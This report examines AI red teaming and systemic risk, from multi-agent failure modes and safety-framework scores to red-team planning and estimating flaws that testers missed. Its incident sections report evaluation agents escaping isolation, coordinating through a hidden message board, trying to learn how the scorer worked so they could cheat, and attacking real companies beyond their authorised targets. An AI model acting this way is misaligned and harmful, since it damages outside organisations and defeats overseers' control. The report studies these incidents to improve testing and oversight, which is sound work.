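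The gap between testing a part and testing the whole grows when several AI agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report, from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six ways in which a group can fail. Suppose the shop adds one agent to check refunds for fraud and another to manage stock:

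- **Cascading reliability failures:** the stock agent misreads a delivery note, and the refund agent pays customers for goods that were never missing.
- **Communication failures:** the refund agent asks for a replacement "if the blue one is in stock", and the condition gets lost on the way.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- **Conformity bias:** the fraud checker accepts a doubtful claim because the refund agent has already approved it.
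- **Deficient theory of mind:** one agent wrongly assumes that another has checked the customer's address.
- **Mixed motives:** the shop rewards the refund agent for speed and the fraud checker for preventing losses, so claims bounce between them while the customer waits.

Testing each agent separately isn't enough. Suppose the refund agent and the fraud checker each accept 2% of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about four in 10,000 of these claims. If they run on the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, both will accept 200 in 10,000. Separate tests would give 2% for each agent in either case, so the shop would have to test the two together to learn how often both accept the same fraudulent claim.

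Reid and colleagues recommend building evidence in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to real consequences. They treat red teaming as one method among several, alongside data from actual use and comparisons with a suitable baseline. Their report covers only agents that a single organisation controls, and mostly concerns agents that fail because they are unreliable. A year later, a group of agents under one company's control failed partly because they were so capable.

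### What developers promise to look for

Developers might find group failures like these if they regularly searched for dangers nobody had listed in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks how far twelve companies commit to such a search. These frameworks are companies' published policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks from their most advanced models.

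Researchers at SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They expect a company to classify known risks, use open-ended red teaming to find unknown ones, and then model how each risk could lead to harm. The later steps depend on finding the risks, because a company can't set a threshold or prepare a safeguard for a risk it hasn't noticed.

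Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen beforehand, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The median score was 16% for identifying risks and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

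These scores measure written commitments. A company may do a lot of open-ended red teaming without promising any, and it may have legal reasons to keep its commitments vague. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. The scoring also follows a standard that one of the researchers helped to write, and companies in a young industry were likely to score badly when compared with aviation. But that doesn't fully explain the scores near zero, since the same assessors gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for risk.

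A list of known dangers can also give a false sense of coverage. Cyberattacks are on most developers' lists, and OpenAI was testing for that danger in July 2026 when its agents attacked a real company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters it uses in its products. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

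METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

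Most of the activity came from agents with tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of stopping.

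METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, had described models searching for the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

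The agents also influenced one another. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents refused to take part. Another paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO". A tester who examined that agent alone might have seen it hesitate and concluded that it was safe, without learning how it would respond to encouragement from others.

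METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and warn that such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The general account is well supported, but the counts are estimates.

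### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the shared service. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
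- On July 5, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

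None of these warnings came from a red-team exercise. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents combined flaws that nobody there knew about. The number of agents may also have mattered. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for others to find. A test with 50 agents would have about a 0.5% chance of producing one, and a run with 20,000 about an 86% chance. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so a careful test with a few dozen could easily have missed the behaviour.

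OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But during its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve how well its monitors spot this type of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different incident.

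After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testers can measure this kind of behaviour once they know to look for it, but the result depends greatly on the instructions and software they use with the model.

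### One outside tester and three laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

All six runs used an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models for several laboratories. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

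In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth run, it broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted first hadn't noticed anything.

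Other laboratories had also used Irregular. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models, while running in Irregular's environment, had attacked a real website, again because a fictional target had the same name. The News reported that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service.

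In separate tests that began on July 25, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, and recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the authorised targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in these tests.

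| Incident | Who ran the environment | Internet access | Irregular involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got through | No |
| Claude models breach three organisations | Irregular | Open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI model attacks a real website | Irregular | Open by mistake | Yes |
| Meta model exploits another company's service | Irregular | Open by mistake | Yes |
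| Models exceed their targets in UK government tests | UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | No |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved the open connection, but only one involved the confusion over the company's name.

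This looks like a real, though fairly small, case of correlated failure. Three competitors relied on the same supplier, and the same mistake exposed outsiders to models from all three. An outside tester is supposed to provide an independent check on a laboratory, but when several laboratories hire the same tester, their checks aren't independent of one another. Irregular wasn't solely at fault, since Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the internet connections before testing and read the logs more carefully.

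The incidents were also rare enough for an ordinary review to miss. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity, which makes an attack on the wrong target hard to spot.

Sharing a tester did help once somebody found the problem. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and contacted Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about the breach involving OpenAI's model. OpenAI therefore learned about this second incident largely because of its own earlier disclosure.

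Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This should prevent similar accidents, but Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it.

A fully simulated internet would avoid the risk to outsiders, but it would contain only the systems its builders thought to include. Models can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software, considered whether it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded that everything was staged.

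### What the UK government's testers caught

In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another laboratory's model had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, although the set-up didn't work. OpenAI says the model was trying to complete its exercise but didn't need to do any of this.

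The Institute found out because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The exercise revealed a danger that testing only the model's answers could not have shown. But the model was using real accounts and services, so the test itself put outsiders at some risk.

The July tests also show that such behaviour is hard to foresee, even for a government body that specialises in it. The testers had named several systems as out of bounds but hadn't explained how the models could use the internet. They noticed the activity three days after the tests began and stopped it within about an hour. The Institute admitted that the models went further than it had anticipated, CyberScoop reported, but a spokesperson told The Record that its investigation had found no harm.

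### Which systemic risks a red team can reach

Red teaming can reach *system-level risk* if its scope includes the tools, people and other agents connected to the model. The shop can follow a parcel through its returns process or test its refund agent and fraud checker together. A laboratory can simulate a network and see whether a model goes beyond its assigned targets. The Hugging Face incident shows the limit of this approach, because the dangerous behaviour emerged among very many agents in an environment that OpenAI believed it had secured. Red teams can make such surprises less likely, but companies also need monitoring that works during tests and staff with the authority to stop a test.

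A single company's red team mostly can't detect *correlated failure*. Testers with access to many models can look for shared weaknesses, as in Gray Swan's competition, where attacks that worked on one model were tried on others. But Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect OpenAI's tests at Irregular. Finding a shared cause requires records from several organisations, with enough detail to match them.

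Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would collect standardised reports of flaws and send them to everyone affected. A company could subscribe to reports about a particular model, much as software firms receive warnings about a faulty component. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who test in good faith. Under this system, the shop could learn about an attack on another shop's assistant before a fraudster tried it on its own.

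Existing incident records are much less useful. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases under Irregular, the connection an investigator would need. But its summary is AI-generated and can't replace the underlying logs. Irregular's own account doesn't give the total number of incidents. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

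METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner. That would have helped at Irregular, where other customers needed to know about the open connection long before anyone could explain every model's behaviour.

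Assessing systemic risk in the EU's sense requires evidence about both the model and how it is used. A red team can show that a model has a dangerous capability and that its safeguards fail under attack, but it can't learn from the model how many businesses have built on it, what they let it do, or how quickly a fix would reach them. The developer may know some of this about its own customers, but only a supervisor with information from several developers could see, for example, that hospitals in five countries depend on models with the same weakness.

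A supervisor would also need to know how much risk each developer considers acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining that level, and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

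## What a disciplined programme would do differently

The shop can't decide how much risk the developer of its model will accept, but it can set its own limits before testing starts. Reformers want every red-teaming programme to do this. CSET, Sinha and colleagues, and Feffer and colleagues in their 2024 critique all want companies to keep red teaming. Reformers argue that a company should settle in advance how a test is designed, how independent the testers are and what happens after a bad result, because a company that decides these things as it goes along can decide them in its own favour.

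The consequences matter because, as CSET puts it, "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it".

### A plan for the refund assistant

Feffer and colleagues ended their critique with a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. The shop might answer the main ones like this:

| Phase | Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What are we testing? | The September version of the assistant with its filter on, in a copy of the shop's systems that holds no real money |
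| Before | Which risks, and how much of each will we accept? | Improper refunds: a success rate no higher than 1%. Honest claims refused: no more than 2%. One customer's address shown to another: any confirmed case blocks the launch |
| Before | Who will test? | Two pairs of specialists from separate firms, and 12 customers, some of whom write in Spanish |
| During | What access do they have? | Each pair spends five days with only what a customer can see, then five with the assistant's instructions and logs |
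| During | What is the budget? | $95,000: $35,000 for each pair, $5,000 for the customers and $20,000 for retesting repairs |
| During | When do they stop? | After ten days, or 15 if either pair finds a launch-blocking flaw in the last two. Immediately if a test reaches a real customer |
| After | Who owns each repair? | The payments engineer for refunds, the database manager for addresses, the head of customer service for wrongful refusals. Each has 14 days |
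| After | Who decides on the launch? | The finance director. The chief executive can overrule her only in writing |

One question in the bank is whether the testers' resources realistically match an adversary's. For the first five days, the testers imitate a fraudster who knows nothing about the system. The other five days make up for the months a real fraudster may have to learn about it. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber red teams first use automated tools to clear away easy flaws, so the shop should run a cheap scan before it pays specialists.

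The stopping rule is based on time because a target number of flaws would be easy to game. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) warn that inspectors who have to find a certain number of defects per page may look for just enough to pass.

Answering the questions would take the shop a few days of meetings. Feffer and colleagues call the bank a starting point and leave its evaluation to later research, so there is no evidence yet that companies using it find or fix more flaws. The bank could also become a form that staff fill in with phrases such as "threat model: misuse". The shop can make such answers harder to give by dating the answers before the test and requiring, for every risk, a number or a result that would block the launch.

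### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose one pair of specialists finds 20 flaws and a second pair finds 15, including 10 that the first pair also found. Together they have found 25 different flaws. The programme can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both pairs missed. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations.

The second pair found ten of the first pair's 20 flaws, or half. If it was equally good at finding the flaws that the first pair missed, its 15 flaws are half of the total:

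estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

About five flaws therefore remain unseen. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends a slightly different formula, which gives a total of 29.5. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone could put the total between 25 and about 36, leaving between zero and about 11 flaws unseen.

The method assumes that the pairs work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both pairs will find the easy ones, and the large overlap will make the search look more complete than it was. The same results could come from a system with 75 flaws:

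| Type of flaw | Found by first pair | Found by second pair | Found by both | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Obscure | 11 | 6 | 1 | 66 |
| All | 20 | 15 | 10 | 75 |

The formula still gives 30, but 50 flaws remain instead of five. One solution, which Geer takes from earlier research, is to sort flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. For the obscure flaws, this gives the correct total, 11 × 6 ÷ 1 = 66. But if the pairs had happened to share two obscure flaws instead of one, the estimate would have been 33.

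Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and sorting can't correct this. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most testing of AI systems is limited to English and that most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders. If both pairs write only in English, the estimate would still be 30 whether the assistant had five or 500 flaws that appear only in Spanish. Hiring from separate firms helps only if the firms look for different things.

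Evidence from ordinary software suggests that capture-recapture estimates are often too low. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements documents and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also found underestimates, and improved them with a correction based on past experience. Geer suggests at least three independent penetration tests of the same target, though in 2015 he knew of nobody who had used the method to estimate undiscovered security flaws.

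Comparing two teams' findings is harder for AI systems because it is unclear what counts as one flaw. If one team reports ten rewordings of an e-mail as ten flaws and the other reports them as one, the overlap between their findings will be meaningless. Someone outside both teams should match the findings, using a rule written beforehand.

There may also be too many flaws to count. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) finds no reason to believe that the number is limited in practice, and recommends fast repairs and systems that can withstand failures. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if there are only six, but makes almost no difference if there are 6,000. The shop should therefore read its estimate as "probably at least five more", and use it to help decide whether to pay for another round or lower the refund limit.

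The second pair cost $35,000 and found five new flaws, at $7,000 each. Their work also provided the information needed for the estimate. A manager who wanted a good score could let the second pair read the first pair's report. If the second pair then confirmed all 20 flaws and found no others, the formula would give a total of 20, with none left to find.

### Planting flaws to test the testers

The shop can also plant flaws in its test copy and see how many the testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this as a way to learn how often security testers find vulnerabilities. For example, an engineer might make the refund tool accept another customer's order number, switch off the filter for attachments, and let a note in Spanish override the refund limit.

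Suppose the testers find eight of ten planted flaws and 16 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found 80% of them, so there are about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 in all. Ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 33. But planting flaws can reveal a blind spot that capture-recapture would miss. If both pairs overlook the note in Spanish, the shop knows that neither tested that route properly.

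The method worked well in a medical setting. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed, and mixed them with the eight originals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, with access only to the model's predictions and no information about which models had flaws.

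It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws. The researchers, who already knew the three kinds of flaw, wrote a script that found all 24.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but very small irregularities, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An auditor that reports everything will find most planted flaws, so the shop should also count false alarms.

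Liu and Yang discovered before the first run that their tool's error messages could reveal the planted code, and they fixed the problem. The shop would need similar care, since a tester who can see which files changed last week can find the planted flaws without attacking. The study used prediction models, not chatbots, and measured detection, so it doesn't show that planting flaws makes a product safer.

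Planting flaws would take an engineer a few days. A planted flaw could also reach the live assistant, so the engineer should keep a list and remove every one before the launch. If the shop plants the same ten flaws each year, the testers will learn to look for them. Nobody can plant a type of flaw they haven't thought of, so a high score is only weak evidence that the testers would catch an unexpected one.

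Later rounds can catch flaws that earlier ones missed, even if they are less productive. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical paper, combines the chances of finding and repairing a flaw through automated tests, human red teams and incidents after launch. Suppose a flaw still present at the start of each round has a 30% chance of being repaired in the first, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. A flaw that none of the methods can detect will remain however many rounds there are.

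### Who should test, and who may stop a launch

No single kind of tester combines full access, freedom from conflicts of interest and the power to stop a launch. The table shows how each kind usually compares on these three points.

| Tester | Access | Conflict of interest | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything | Works for the company that wants to launch | Only if management grants it |
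| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the next contract | Usually none |
| Public exercise | Usually a test interface for a limited time | Organisers need companies to submit their systems | None |
| State institute | Whatever the law or the developer allows | May depend on developers' goodwill, under a government that wants the industry to grow | Only if the law grants it |

A state institute is unlikely to test one shop's assistant, but it could test the model that the shop and thousands of others rent. Under the shop's plan, hired pairs of testers bring an outside view and report to a finance director who can block the launch. She wants the company to make money, but she would also have to explain any losses from fraud.

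Feffer and colleagues suggest a mix of internal and external testers, as long as the company must disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded. They also cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories, in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The survey shows wide support for outside testing, but not that such testing works or that staff would let outsiders block a release.

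There is little evidence on the effect of giving testers the power to stop a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can stop its own release after bad test results. But none of the red-teaming research discussed here compares companies whose testers can block a launch with companies whose testers can't.

A veto can cause delay, sometimes over flaws that turn out to be harmless. It also stops nothing if the chief executive overrides it every time, which publishing the number of overrides would reveal. A hired firm would find it easier to be blunt if its contract covered several tests and the client couldn't cancel it over an unwelcome result.

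### What public exercises have shown

Public red teaming brings in people whom AI companies and their contractors would not normally hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments, developers and the public run such exercises together. It describes three from 2024, all organised with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

The first was part of a NIST pilot in September and October and open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, who attacked three language models online. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

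The second exercise took place at a security conference in October. The organisers drew testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked systems that four model owners had submitted, looking for six categories of risk from NIST's generative AI profile. They also judged how useful the profile was for red teaming, which few exercises ask of their testers.

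The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government is pursuing.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can deliver meaningful results and that most countries or regions developing AI could run them. Their short paper doesn't report how many flaws were found, what share developers fixed or what the exercises cost. Several of its authors also worked for the organisations that ran the exercises. The paper shows that a government can recruit hundreds of volunteers for this work, but not that the volunteers found flaws a good internal team would have missed.

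Choosing the top scorers for the second exercise produced a more skilled team, but people who are good at breaking chatbots may have little in common with the confused customers a public exercise could represent.

Singh and colleagues also favour public involvement, partly to correct the imbalance of power between developers and the people their systems affect. That requires giving the public some influence over what counts as harm and what happens after the testing. A weekend event where volunteers test a company's model is mainly publicity if the company assigns nobody to follow up on the findings.

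A small business whose product was accepted into a red-teaming exercise might get dozens of testers for less than it would pay one specialist, but it would have to build a safe test copy and sort through many duplicate reports.

### CSET's recommendations

Besides better measurement, CSET's workshop made recommendations on scope, transparency and incentives. On scope, it recommended testing whole systems and adding limited releases to small groups of users, as software companies do with beta tests. The shop could let 200 customers use the assistant for a month, with a $20 refund limit, to learn how people behave when they haven't been asked to attack it.

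CSET also suggests listing what a model may do, instead of trying to list everything it mustn't. The shop's assistant might be allowed to look up an order, explain the returns policy and request a refund. Testers would then try to make it do anything else.

To improve transparency, CSET wants companies to publish enough about a red-teaming exercise for outsiders to assess it, and wants a standards body such as NIST to collect best practices. To change incentives, it considers making developers liable for the harm their models cause, and setting rules aimed at particular groups, such as children, or particular content, such as sexual images made without consent.

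CSET acknowledges that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify, and that liability might not make companies more open. Its recommendations come from expert discussion, and it offers no trial showing that any of them reduces harm. Best practices can also become a checklist, and a company worried about lawsuits might prefer a tester who writes little down.

### Protection for outside testers

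Outside researchers can't freely test a system if they fear the company will sue them or close their accounts. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. For their 2026 study of testers' instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack closed models, received no reply, and left those models out.

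Cybersecurity has a model for such protection. Sinha and colleagues say the company should grant reasonable legal protection through bug bounties and research exemptions, and let testers publish their findings after a grace period. In return, testers stay within agreed limits and report flaws responsibly. The shop could promise not to sue testers who use a test account, take no real money, stop if they see another customer's data, and report the flaw within 48 hours.

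Reports should also reach other companies whose models have the same flaw. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google released models vulnerable to the training-data attack on ChatGPT after OpenAI had patched it. Better coordination might have prevented this, although one case isn't enough to judge how often it would help.

To protect researchers, the shop would need some legal advice and someone to read their reports, many of which will be mistaken. A fraudster who is caught might claim to be a researcher, so the protection needs specific limits. A promise of protection means little if nobody reads the reports, or if researchers must sign an agreement never to publish.

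### Disclosing what nobody tested

In a 2024 critique, Feffer and colleagues argue that a red-team report should at minimum state the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings, and what other evaluations it carried out. They also want reports to name significant risks that the testers knowingly left out. They have since asked for the testers' instructions too, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

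A useful disclosure from the shop might read: "We did not test voice calls, refunds in foreign currencies or misuse by our own staff." A customer who pays in euros would know that the tests didn't cover her refunds, and a regulator could ask why the shop didn't test for misuse by staff. A fraudster would also learn where to look, so the shop might delay publishing the list until it has tested those areas or limited possible losses. Sinha and colleagues note that many AI flaws have no known fix, which may justify a longer delay before publishing details of an attack.

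Publishing a list of what the red team did not test is probably the easiest of the reforms, since a company that has written down its scope already knows most of what it left out. There is little direct evidence that this disclosure leads to safer products, but it lets readers compare a company's claims with its testing if the list is specific. A general statement such as "no test can cover every risk" would not help them, because it is true of any exercise.
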